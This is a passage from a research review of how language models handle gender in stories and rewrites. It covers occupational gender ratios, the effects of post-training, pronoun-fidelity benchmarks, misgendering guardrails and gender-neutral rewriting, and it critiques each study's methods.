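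They also speculate that developers introduced the neutral wording as a guardrail against bias. This is in tension with one of their reasons for choosing animals, that developers probably hadn't built guardrails for such stories. A habit learned from stories about people could have spread to animals, but they didn't test any model before and after post-training. "It" is also a normal English pronoun for an animal. Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single animal, although one would expect a model trained to use inclusive language to do so. In the river stories, the models gave dogs a gender more often than people did (64% against 57%), which doesn't look like a general rule against gendering.

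The human baseline has its own problems. The 1,327 respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, recruited through social media and email with a chance to win merchandise. Of those who reported their gender, 56% were women. Their instructions began with a misleading remark about a study from the 1980s, meant to hide the survey's purpose, and included a question about what the animal did. The models' prompts included neither. The 25% therefore reflects how one site's readers finish a story on the spot, and novelists or children's authors might do something different. Still, the readership would have to be very unusual to explain the whole gap.

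The characters' gender also varied by animal. More than half of the models' feminine characters were cats. Of 3,400 stories about bears, eight had a feminine bear.

### People at work

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen et al.) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. The prompt required the main character's full name, and software inferred the character's gender from it, correctly in 98.8% of the 3,000 stories that the researchers checked. A model can't easily invent a full name that suggests no gender, so this prompt nearly rules out a neutral answer.

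Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the characters. To compare this with a benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the averaged male proportion deviation (AMPD):

AMPD = average over occupations of (model's share of men − benchmark's share of men)

A negative score means the model writes fewer men than the benchmark predicts. All ten models scored between −0.14 and −0.29 against US labour statistics. GPT-4o's score of −0.19 means its share of men was on average 19 percentage points below the labour statistics. Scores were about 0.05 lower when the benchmark was people's ratings of how male each job seems.

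AMPD can miss large errors for individual jobs. An average of differences equals the difference between the averages, so the score depends only on the overall share of men, not on which jobs they have. Suppose two jobs are each 60% male in reality, and a model makes one 30% male and the other 90%. Its AMPD is zero, even though it has introduced a 60-point difference between the jobs.

For that reason, Chen and colleagues also ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of occupations that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over the ten models, tau was 0.56 against the labour statistics and 0.65 against the ratings. Ignoring ties, the models ordered about 78% of pairs as the labour market does and 82% as the raters did. So the models raised the share of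 women in almost every occupation but largely kept the occupations in their usual order.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models follow stereotypes more closely than reality. All ten models lean that way, but the gap is small, only about one pair in 70 for GPT-4o. Part of the gap may come from the labour statistics, which often group several jobs together. For example, "writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one labour figure.

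A ranking also gives little information about how mixed each job is. *Generating the Modal Worker* tested four models by having them generate profiles with a gender field, usually 10,000 per model for each of 41 occupations. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium, every profile in the typical occupation had the same gender. GPT-4's profiles were nearly as uniform, while Gemini 2.5 gave the more common gender 89% of the time. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles was the opposite of the real one, and 20 of those reversals were towards women. For example, about 15% of US engineers were women in the paper's labour data, compared with 78% of Gemini's.

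As evidence that debiasing caused this, Chen and colleagues cite GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no modern post-training and gave 82% of its stories a male protagonist. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size, training text and ability to follow a request, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

### One model at four stages of training

Gadhia and colleagues could test this better with the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy of the model after each stage of training. They compared the base model, which has only had pretraining, with the versions from after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

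At each stage, the model wrote short narratives about people in 15 occupations, with and without a university education. For half of the 19,200 narratives, the prompt stated the person's gender. For the other half, the prompt included an instruction to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity, which again pushed the model strongly to choose a gender. A second language model then labelled each character's gender. Its labels were correct for 90.5% of the narratives with a stated gender.

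The table compares each later stage with the base model. The odds ratios are for narratives where the user left gender open. The last two columns are for narratives where the user stated a gender, and show how much more varied the content became, in standard deviations.

| Stage | Odds ratio for a woman (95% interval) | Variety, stated men | Variety, stated women |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.31 (1.72–3.11) | +0.99 | +0.27 |
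| DPO | 2.77 (1.65–4.65) | +0.69 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| RLVR | 3.14 (2.14–4.62) | +0.84 | +0.13 (not significant) |

Odds here are the number of women divided by the number of men. If the base model portrayed 40% of the people in an occupation as women, these ratios would raise the share to 61%, 65% and 68%. Most of the rise comes with SFT, and the later increases are uncertain because the intervals overlap so much.

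The prompt also changed at that first step. A base model can't reliably follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it a passage to continue that ended in words like "The nurse is", and gave the later versions an ordinary instruction. Gao and Kreiss found that rewording a prompt can shift a model's pronouns considerably, so part of the 2.31 may come from the new wording. The prompt stayed the same from SFT to RLVR, and the odds rose by about another third.

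The 7.7% surplus of female words in the SFT dataset is too small to explain this rise. Most occupations in the dataset also appear more often with men than with women, which should have pushed the model the other way.

This doesn't fully rule out the dataset as the cause. Gadhia and colleagues searched the users' requests for the gender of people in each occupation, but SFT normally teaches a model to imitate the answers. A fairly small number of answers with invented women in professional jobs might affect the stories a model later writes more than millions of pronouns in other contexts. Nobody has tested this, so the cause remains unknown.

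Occupation had a much larger effect than post-training. In the same analysis, the odds of getting a woman were more than a thousand times higher for a secretary than for a carpenter. Within the same occupation, a university education doubled the odds. This fits the pattern in *Generating the Modal Worker*, where women were most overrepresented in professional jobs like engineering and men in manual ones like construction.

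The results on variety concern users who do state a gender. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much narratives written for the same prompt differed in meaning. In the base model, narratives about women were slightly more varied than those about men, but after post-training they were less varied by about half a standard deviation. Someone who repeatedly asks for a story about a woman engineer would therefore get more similar stories than someone who asks for one about a man. This loss of variety didn't appear when the model chose the gender.

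The stories about women did not get worse in general. After SFT and DPO, the vocabulary within each story became more varied for women than for men. Post-training also made the narratives less positive for both, but the drop was smaller for women.

### How models describe the women they add

The number of women in a model's stories does not measure what they are like. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. Women outnumbered men on average, and more so in the two newer models. In an earlier version, they noted that technicians, plumbers, janitors and carpenters were exceptions, with little change in the share of women.

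They then looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender within the same occupation. They did this both for texts where the model had chosen the gender and for texts where the prompt had stated it, and compared the resulting word lists:

score = distance to the words for stated women − distance to the words for stated men

Each distance is the average gap between every word and the word closest in meaning on the other list. Suppose the words a model uses for characters it chose to make women are 0.40 away from its words for women specified by the user and 0.55 away from its words for men specified by the user. The score is 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15, and the minus sign means that the model's words for the women it chose are closer to its words for the specified women.

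In every occupation that could be tested, women had negative scores and men had positive ones. So when a model makes a doctor a woman without being asked to, it describes her in some of the ways it would if the user had asked for a woman, rather than changing only the pronoun. On average, this resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5.

Words related to empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, diversity and advocacy were more typical of women, and words related to sports were more typical of men. If the user asked only for an engineer, added references to empathy and yoga are gender stereotypes as this report uses the term. The case for calling "inspiring" and "award-winning" stereotypes is weaker. Mickel and colleagues argue that such words credit success to individual effort and hide the obstacles women face, but many readers would see an award-winning woman engineer as the opposite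 of a stereotype. Not every old pattern survived; in the earlier version, words about family were more typical of men.

The method also tests whether differences exist but doesn't measure how noticeable they are. With at least 100 texts for each gender, a word can be significantly more common in women's biographies and still be missing from most of them.

In *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave 112 story prompts to four newer chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot). The stories gave men plans and ambitions, while women got emotions, relationships and caring roles. This op-ed deserves less weight because it is based on a small test, but the stereotypes it describes are more harmful than one about liking yoga.

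Mickel and colleagues warn that adding women without changing how models describe them could be counterproductive. If 30% of the women in a model's stories have a stereotyped trait, raising the number of women from 20 to 70 per 100 stories raises the number with that trait from 6 to 21, but it also adds 35 women without it. Even a woman engineer with a stereotyped trait, such as doing yoga, weakens the link between engineering and men, so readers are probably not better off with almost no women engineers. Developers should still measure both how many women a model writes about and how it describes them, because success on one is weak evidence of success on the other.

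### What should the mix be?

Suppose 40% of the engineers in a model's stories are women. That is 25 points above women's share of engineers in the US labour force and 10 points below an even split. A paper could report this result as overcorrection or as bias against women, depending on which benchmark it uses.

The labour force is the most common baseline, and it makes sense when the text is supposed to represent a real population. For example, a company that tests a product on a thousand invented customers needs them to resemble its actual customers. The baseline makes less sense for fiction, because the figures describe one country in one year and don't cover animal characters. Matching them consistently would also mean copying other inequalities, such as the pay gap, which few people would want a developer to add to stories. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, men earned a median of $7,592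 a year more than women across the occupations with usable data, while three of the four models typically gave both the same salary.

Comparing a model with **human writers** shows whether it exaggerates what people already do, as it does in the animal stories. But human writing is a poor target, because people's own stories are skewed. Even among *The Pudding*'s readers, three-quarters of the gendered animals were male. Stereotyping also doesn't necessarily fade as writers include more women. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026) analyzed characters in film and television and found that gender stereotyping remained largely stable over time.

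With **an even split**, a character's job reveals nothing about their gender, so the model adds no association that the user didn't ask for. The split has to hold within each occupation, since a model could reach 50% overall by making every chef a woman and every electrician a man. This is less realistic, because half of all carpenters in stories would be women, far more than on building sites, but a user who reads one story about a woman carpenter is unlikely to find it implausible. A strict split between two genders also leaves out non-binary people, who are missing from the labour statistics too and never appeared in the texts Mickel and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1.

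Developers can also set **no target**. The model will still produce some distribution of genders, one that comes from old associations in the training text and from side effects of post-training that even the developers may not understand.

For ordinary stories, a roughly even split between male and female characters within each occupation seems the best default, since users can still ask for a particular gender. Other details in the request should also override this default. For example, most nurses in a story set on a hospital ward in 1950 should be women. Models can also use neutral wording, but developers should report it separately, so that a model can't look balanced by writing "it" most of the time and "he" in nearly all the other cases.

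Developers can fix the worst results before settling this debate. About 23% of US chefs are women, but at least one model in *Generating the Modal Worker* made every chef a woman, which matches neither the labour statistics nor an even split. Eight feminine bears in 3,400 stories is far below both an even split and the share in stories people write.

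## When the user states a gender

When a user states a character's gender, researchers can check whether the model follows it. They can give the model a person and a pronoun, ask for some text, and see whether the text uses that pronoun. The better models of 2025 usually kept "he" and "she", and many of their known failures involve people whose pronoun doesn't match the gender associated with their name or job. The tests are worse at detecting over-neutralisation, because some of them accept "they", or no pronoun at all, for a character the user called "he".

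### Filling in a blank

Each item in MISGENDERED, a 2023 benchmark, states a person's pronouns and then leaves a gap for the model to fill. An item in this style might read: "Tom's pronouns are he/him/his/his/himself. Tom works nights. ___ sleeps until noon." The benchmark combines names, pronouns and sentence templates into more than 3.8 million items, which cover all five forms of each pronoun.

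Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, ran an updated version of the original study on five newer models. The older models in the original study filled 75.9% of the gaps correctly when the pronoun was "he" or "she", 31.0% when it was "they", and 7.6% when it was a neopronoun, a newer alternative such as "xe" or "ze". The table gives the newer models' percentages, first for prompts with only the test item and then for prompts that also included solved examples.

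| Model | he | she | they | he, with examples | she, with examples | they, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 99.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 86.4 | 89.0 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 77.9 | 83.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 76.3 | 80.6 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 80.3 | 85.1 | 98.4 |

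GPT-4o also scored at least 95% on each of eight neopronouns, a large improvement since 2023. DeepSeek-V3 scored very low without examples, but it may have misunderstood what kind of answer to give. Its scores jumped once it had seen solved examples, and it did well on another pronoun task in the same study, so the low scores probably don't mean that it misgendered most people.

More surprisingly, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet were better at "they" than at "he", and so were all five models when given solved examples. Four of the five got worse at "he" with the examples, although Tang and colleagues say the examples helped every model.

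A model that leaned towards neutral wording would produce this pattern, but so would other faults. The published scores show only whether an answer was right, so the wrong answers may have been "they", "she", or the wrong form of the right pronoun, such as "him" for "his". Some of the errors could also come from items that paired "he" with a woman's name.

A gap just after a declaration is also about as easy as the task gets. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes a harder benchmark, RUFF, which never declares a pronoun and just uses it in a sentence about, say, a technician. Some items then add a sentence about somebody else before the gap. In experiments from 2024, one such sentence cut accuracy by 34%, on items where people make almost no mistakes. A story about a nurse is full of sentences like this, because Tom has patients. (*GRUFF* (2026) covers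 pronoun fidelity in German.)

### Letting the model continue the text

In a free-continuation test, the model gets a sentence or two about someone and writes what comes next. This is closer to ordinary use than filling in a blank, which few users ask a chatbot to do.

Filling a gap is much easier to score than free writing, so it would be useful if the two kinds of test gave the same results. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) checked this on six open models, using three benchmarks that they converted so each could run both ways. For the probability version, they put "he", "she", "they" and "xe" into the gap in turn and took whichever made the whole text most probable. For the generation version, they had the model write a short continuation and took the first pronoun in it.

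The two versions disagreed on 20.2% of the items, and on 24.2% of those about someone who uses "xe". Much of their agreement on the rest could be chance, because passes are common on both tests. For example, if a model passes each test on 90% of the items and its failures on the two tests are independent, the tests will still agree on 82% of the items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

A correlation coefficient corrects for this, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On MISGENDERED, the correlations ranged from about −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns. Whether a model fills a particular gap correctly therefore barely predicts whether it will use the right pronoun when it continues the same text.

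On TANGO, a benchmark designed for free continuation, the correlations were much higher, from 0.40 to 0.76. But the gaps in that comparison came from the model's own continuations. If a model writes a sentence with "she" in it, the rest probably suits "she" as well, so the method itself produces some of the correlation.

Two of the researchers also read 2,400 continuations of items from MISGENDERED and RUFF and found that models often avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or job. The automatic check counts this as correct because no wrong pronoun appears, so a model could get a perfect score without using any pronouns.

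The check has other flaws because it looks only at the first pronoun. It misses a later "she" that refers to Tom, and it marks the model down if the first pronoun refers to Tom's patient. It also ignores nouns, and some models' output called Elizabeth a girl even though the prompt gave Elizabeth's pronouns as he/him/his.

Subramonian and colleagues noticed that a pronoun stated for one person can carry over to others, though they didn't count how often this happened. If the doctor was "she", the patient tended to be "she" too. A user who states Tom's gender may therefore get men in the other roles on the ward without asking for them.

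### When the name and the pronoun don't match

Models sometimes infer a person's gender from their name even when the pronoun conflicts with it. In a second task, Tang and colleagues gave models a short description of a named person, with a pronoun, and asked whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. When a woman's name came with "he", GPT-4o answered "male" 98.2% of the time, but Qwen2.5-72B did so only 52.8% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 41.7%. Claude followed the pronoun much more often when a man's name came with "she" (91.5%).

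The paper's summary figure for Claude on mismatched names and pronouns, 95.6%, obscures this result. About four-fifths of the mismatched items use neopronouns, which Claude handled well. A low score on this task isn't quite the same as misgendering, because some people who use "he" are non-binary and the scores don't show which wrong option Claude picked.

In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) saw the same conflict when models continued text freely. They took sentence openings from TANGO, swapped in each of 11 sets of pronouns, and had 22 models continue them. One opening described an author named Sophia as "best known for his book". Claude 4 Sonnet changed "his" to "her" and continued with "she". DeepSeek R1, which the researchers tested separately, discussed whether the name and the pronoun could belong together, even though the prompt told it simply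 to continue the sentence.

Keeping "his", and perhaps asking about it, seems clearly better than correcting it, because the model can't distinguish a typo from a man called Sophia. Changing the pronoun may misgender a real person in a text he wrote about himself, which is worse than leaving a typo that the user can fix in a second. Claude's correction is still understandable, since the opening doesn't specify Sophia's pronouns and a user who had mistyped would welcome the help.

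Across the 11 sets of pronouns, GPT-4o averaged 73% in Shan and colleagues' test and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 75%. Both averaged about 97% in Tang and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test, which used the same 11 sets. Scoring explains part of the difference, because Shan and colleagues count a missing pronoun as a failure, and almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had no pronoun.

Most of the large models still scored above 90% on "he" and "she". The models lost most of their points on neopronouns, which they usually replaced with "he" or "she". Gemini 1.5 Flash replaced neopronouns with "they" more often than any other model. For someone who uses "xe", "they" is probably a milder error than "she", but it still discards what the user stated.

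### Rewriting a text that already has genders in it

People often ask a chatbot to rewrite or summarise something they have written, which requires the model only to preserve the people in the text, not to invent any. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built at Apple. It contains 640 short English texts, mostly in the style of messages and emails, by 100 native speakers from Ireland, India and the United States. In each text, the writer identifies a main person by a name, a job, a title such as "Mrs" or a family word such as "husband", then uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person.

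In late April 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once to make it funnier, for a total of 2,560 rewrites. A language model identified the pronouns in each rewrite, and the researchers checked its labels by hand.

When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the main person in fewer than 5% of the rewrites. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often supplied a gender, and they followed stereotypes when they did, making nurses "she" and doctors "he". For nouns with no strong gender association, such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she". One of Gemini's rewrites called a social worker of unstated gender "the nice lady".

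Titles and family words had the highest rates of this, which makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. A message about Mrs Thompson indicates her gender even if it contains no pronoun, and most readers would continue it with "she". The results for jobs are better evidence of stereotyping, because the word "nurse" doesn't indicate a gender.

The models sometimes assigned a gender to the writer of a text. One writer announced a wedding to Kelsey and looked forward to calling "her my wife". In Gemini's funny version, Kelsey had agreed to "make an honest man out of me", though the writer never claimed to be a man. A woman who asked for help with her own wedding announcement would have good reason to be annoyed by this.

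The misgendering rate of under 5% doesn't measure over-neutralisation, because the scoring rules allow a model to switch to neutral pronouns or drop pronouns entirely. A model that changed every "he" and "she" to "they" would score zero. Kotek and colleagues accept that "they" can misgender someone who has stated a preference for a gendered pronoun, but say their texts contain no such case. This is a narrow view of what a user has stated, because someone who writes "send me his card" about a florist has told the model that the florist is a man.

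The benchmarks therefore differ on whether a model has treated Tom correctly. The table shows how each would score a text about him after the user calls him "he".

| Test | "She" for Tom | "They" for Tom | Only Tom's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap (MISGENDERED) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Continuation, scored by the first pronoun | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Continuation (GIFI) | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
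| Rewriting (ProText) | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |

Kotek and colleagues saw some neutralisation, which they describe separately from their main rates. Gemini's rewrites changed "he" to "they" for a florist, a hairdresser and a graphic designer. The researchers saw this only where the pronoun went against the stereotype for the job or where the job was neutral.

When a model removes the stated gender of people who contradict a stereotype, it defeats the purpose of debiasing. Suppose a model rewrites 100 emails, each about a different florist, and 80 of the florists are women and 20 are men. If it removes the gender of five men and none of the women, the share of men among florists whose gender is still stated falls from 20% to about 16%. The collection becomes more stereotyped, even though each rewritten email is inoffensive.

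The evidence for this pattern is weak. Neutralisation was one of several side observations that together made up 2.2% of the data, and the paper doesn't report a separate rate for it. The texts about jobs also include 40 in which the pronoun goes against the stereotype and only 20 in which it fits, so even random switches would have mostly affected people in jobs untypical of their gender. A larger test could easily settle this by counting every "he" and "she" that turns into "they".

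The researchers suggest that misgendering may have been so rare because of developers' efforts to reduce bias, but it may also have been rare because copying a pronoun from a 66-word text is easy. They had no version of either model made without the bias efforts to use as a comparison.

### Instructions for known and unknown genders

A developer can instruct a model on how to treat people whose gender is known and people whose gender isn't. In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) wrote such instructions, which they call guardrails, for 42 languages and dialects.

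They measure two errors separately. A *gender mistake* is misgendering someone, such as calling a woman "he" in a summary, and a *gender assumption* is gendering someone whose gender is unstated, such as calling a doctor "he". A single misgendering score would combine the two, even though a model can easily improve on one while getting worse on the other. For example, a model that uses neutral wording whenever it is in doubt will make fewer assumptions, but it may also stop using genders it was given.

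The team started from a writing style guide for each language and asked ten native speakers how much they agreed with it. German speakers were divided over the gender asterisk, as in "Kolleg\*innen" for colleagues of any gender. The final German guardrail therefore allows the asterisk only sparingly, and only if the user has already used it. It recommends neutral nouns for people in general but calls for a real person's preferred pronouns. A plain instruction to avoid bias has no such rule for known genders, which may be one reason plain instructions have so many unwanted side effects.

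To test the guardrails, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise 20 invented meetings per language with and without them. Native speakers of 27 languages rated the summaries:

| Measure | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% |
| Quality (0 to 2) | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Raters judged quality by whether a summary covered the key points, identified the participants and read fluently. They ignored gender errors, so the scores measure whether the guardrails made the summaries clumsy or incomplete. The guardrails apparently didn't, although the scores are so close to the maximum that an improvement would be hard to detect.

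The guardrails were less reliable when the user stated a gender than when the gender was left open. Gender assumptions became less common in 96% of the languages, but gender mistakes became less common in only 54%. Mistakes became slightly more common in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian. With 20 meetings per language, a change in one or two summaries could account for these increases, so they aren't strong evidence of harm in any one language.

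However, this is a good argument for using human raters. When GPT-4o judged the same summaries, it reported fewer gender mistakes in all four of those languages, so a developer who relied on it would have had no warning. Its agreement with the human raters about gender mistakes was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Unlike the scoring rules in ProText, the definition of misgendering that Sitaram and colleagues use includes neutral wording for someone whose gendered pronouns are known. But they report a single rate for all gender mistakes, so it wouldn't show whether the guardrails replaced some wrong pronouns with needlessly neutral ones.

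### Asking for a stereotyped character

Users who request a character often specify traits as well as gender, and sometimes those traits are stereotyped, as with a 1950s housewife who loves her role. No published study from 2026 seems to have tested whether models write such characters faithfully when users explicitly ask for them.

The closest evidence suggests that models reliably follow a stated gender. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), models wrote about people with a stated job, a male, female or neutral persona, and in most cases a stated personality. A hand check of 200 texts per model found that all of them followed the prompt. If a model has no failures in 200 random texts, its true failure rate is probably below about 1.5%. The researchers had already regenerated texts that were incomplete or switched language,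 so users would see somewhat more failures than this check suggests.

Traits are a harder case than gender. Models can clearly write stereotyped female characters, since they do so even when nobody wants them. *Fabula* (2026) describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, one of whom complained that the female characters came out "timid, quiet, shy". The model had kept the character's gender but added a stereotyped personality. Gadhia and colleagues found a related problem. After post-training, models wrote less varied stories when the user specified a woman than when the user specified a man.

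Writing a stereotype on request, without adding more than the user asked for, is a separate task. Bouchouchi and colleagues' fine-tuned models wrote stereotypes on request, but the researchers didn't check whether the text matched what a novelist might have wanted.

Researchers could adapt the set-ups of several other studies. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) covers long role-play with characters such as Gaston, the conceited hunter in "Beauty and the Beast", whose description mentions "toxic masculinity". A model that plays Gaston as polite has failed to follow the description, so a character like this is a good test of whether a model softens a requested stereotype. The prompt in *StereoTales* (2026) describes the main character and leaves the model to fill in the rest of their background. In *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), the prompt gives the gender of the child who will hear a bedtime story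 and lets the model choose the characters. These two studies were designed to find stereotypes that the model adds by itself, so neither measures whether the model can write one that the user requests.

Some checks might penalise a faithful answer. *SpecEval* (2025) tests models against written rules of behaviour, including one labelled "no_stereotypes". The contented housewife breaks that rule unless the grader makes an exception for requested characters. One demonstration in *Acmite* replaces a rational male leader and an emotional female assistant with a gender-neutral discussion. This revision is sensible if the model invented the pair, but not if the user asked for them.

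A proper test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could ask a model for stories about a housewife who loves her role, a househusband who loves his, and one of each who hates it. They would need to score separately whether the model keeps the stated gender and the requested attitude, and count stereotyped traits the user never mentioned, such as helplessness with money. The comparison between the two contented characters would be the most informative. If the househusband stays happy throughout while the housewife starts to long for an office job, the model is overriding the user because of the character's gender, which none of the pronoun tests would detect.

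## Gender-neutral wording and how natural it reads

Neutral wording can drop a gender the user stated, as in "Tom finished their shift", but some users want it, such as someone writing a job advert who doesn't know who will apply. It is fairly easy to write in English. Most of the awkwardness comes from software that swaps words without regard to the sentence, or from neutralising a sentence that is specifically about men or women. Neutral wording is much harder in Italian and German, because their grammar marks gender on articles and adjectives as well as nouns, and models often fail to produce it even when asked.

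### Word lists, rules and learned rewriters

The simplest rewriter is a word list that turns "fireman" into "firefighter" and "he" into "they". It soon runs into trouble with "her", which should become "their" in "her pen" but "them" in "the pen belongs to her". The verbs have to change too. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021), in *They, Them, Theirs*, dealt with these problems in three steps:

1. A word list replaces "he", "she" and nouns such as "fireman".
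2. A parser, which analyses the grammar of the sentence, finds the verbs that go with "he" or "she", and a set of rules makes them plural ("grows" becomes "grow").
3. When a pronoun has two possible replacements, GPT-2 scores both versions of the sentence, and the program keeps the one with the lower perplexity.

They ran this program on 15 million Wikipedia sentences and trained a small model on the results to do the whole rewrite at once. To test both, they compared 500 rewritten sentences with neutral versions written by people. Before any rewriting, the word error rate was only 12.4%, because most words in a gendered sentence don't need to change. The program reduced it to 0.63% and the trained model to 0.99%. At the program's rate, a 500-word page would contain about three wrong words.

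These figures apply only to sentences about one person. Sun and colleagues left out sentences with several people to avoid ambiguity, and they warn that the model isn't suitable for general text. It wasn't built for a story about a nurse and her patients, for example.

*NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) also has a rule-based version and a learned one. The learned version did better in the paper's own tests. But when Bartl and Leavy tried it on a messier mixture of web pages, news and Wikipedia in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, it often turned email addresses and rare words into gibberish, so they used the rule-based version instead.

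A general chatbot can do the same rewriting when prompted, but it makes different mistakes. Most of GPT-3.5's errors in *GATE X-E* (2024) were unrelated changes to the sentence or incorrect replies that no rewrite was needed.

### Training a model on neutral text

Developers can also use a rewriter to prepare training text. For *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) searched a sample of web text for nouns that begin or end with "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". They removed surnames and other false matches, then chose a neutral replacement for each noun by hand. Including plurals, their catalogue has 692 pairs of terms, compared with 91 in the list that *NeuTral Rewriter* used.

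In one study, researchers replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones in about half a million tokens of text, then made a second version in which "he" and "she" also became "they". They trained three small models on each version and tested them with CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences (ideally 50% of the time).

RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, started at 60.2%. After one pass through the text, it scored 50.2% with neutral nouns alone and 56.3% with both neutral nouns and neutral pronouns. After three passes, the version with neutral pronouns scored 49.0%, slightly closer to the ideal than the 52.9% with neutral nouns alone. For the other two models, the two versions' scores never differed by more than half a point.

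Rewriting the pronouns therefore had no consistent benefit on this test, and it is the riskier part of the method. In one training sentence, the rewrite replaced "he" with "they" and "newsmen" with "reporters". A model trained on enough sentences like this could learn that a person's stated gender has no effect on the pronoun, which would be a problem for Tom. Neutral nouns don't carry the same risk, so a developer could use those and leave the pronouns alone.

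The results also varied between tests. On a test made from Reddit comments, one of the three models became more biased in every version of the experiment. Bartl and Leavy didn't check whether the models got worse at ordinary language tasks, although they warn that their replacements may have produced nonsensical sentences.

Neutral text also leaves much of the stereotyping in place. In their other study, Bartl and Leavy trained word representations from scratch on text without "he" or "she". A measure of how strongly men's names were linked to careers and women's names to family fell only from 1.28 to 1.06. The text still contained the names and the stories about what people with those names did.

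An earlier experiment shows how clumsy replacements can damage a model. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, trained BERT on 100 sentences in which "he" had become phrases like "he or she" and "boy" had become "either girl or boy". BERT's stereotype score on StereoSet improved from 60.3 to 58.0, but its language modelling score fell from 84.2 to 78.7, and its combined icat score fell slightly, from 66.9 to 66.0. Thakur and colleagues blame the "odd-sounding sentences" that such replacements can create. Replacing "he" with "they" and "schoolgirl" with "schoolkid" barely lowered the language modelling score, but it didn't reduce the stereotypes either.

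### How neutral sentences go wrong

Replacing "-man" with "-person" works for "chairperson" but can also produce words that people don't use, such as "fireperson", which Bartl and Leavy give as an example to avoid. They looked for an established word first, so "crewman" became "crew member" and "hitman" became "assassin". The short list of replacements that Sun and colleagues published contains a mistake, changing the singular "policewoman" to the plural "police officers".

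Gender-neutral rewriting can produce verbs that don't agree with their subjects. Sun and colleagues' program produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark" because the parser misread the second verb, but their trained model got this sentence right. A modern chatbot should rarely make such a mistake, because it writes the sentence as a whole.

**Unclear reference** is harder to avoid, because a sentence can be grammatical and still ambiguous. One of Bartl and Leavy's examples is about Zachary, a fireman who is always ready to help people but dislikes commitment because his parents didn't get on. The rewritten sentence ends "since their parents' relationship was marked by conflict, they are opposed to commitments". "Their parents" could now be the parents of the people he helps, and "they" could be Zachary, those people or the parents. Repeating his name would fix this, but the easiest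 fix is to keep the original "he".

**Nouns in place of pronouns.** The crudest method that Thakur and colleagues tried replaces every gendered word with "person", so "She is good at what she does" would become "Person is good at what person does". Chatbots don't write like that, but they sometimes avoid pronouns in ways that are nearly as noticeable. In the rewriting test by Kotek and colleagues, someone wrote that their partner, Parker, wanted to go skydiving, and GPT-4o's version called the writer "an individual" who had "found themselves at a crossroads". Gemini's funny version of a message about a baby named Kai included the question "The kid itself?" Neutral wording was legitimate in both cases because neither message stated a gender. The requested styles explain some of the oddness, though a parent might still object to "itself".

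Neutral wording can make a sentence about women false. A speaker in the European Parliament said that women are the people who suffer most in war zones. For a test of translation, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025, *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*) had professional translators write neutral versions of many such sentences, including ones that should have kept their gender. In one Italian version, "we women" became "we human beings", which removes the comparison the speaker was making. Two of the Spanish versions keep the meaning by referring to "people of feminine gender", which is a needlessly long way to say "women". The translators were skilled and had guidelines, so better technique wouldn't have solved the problem, which is that a sentence about women shouldn't have been made neutral.

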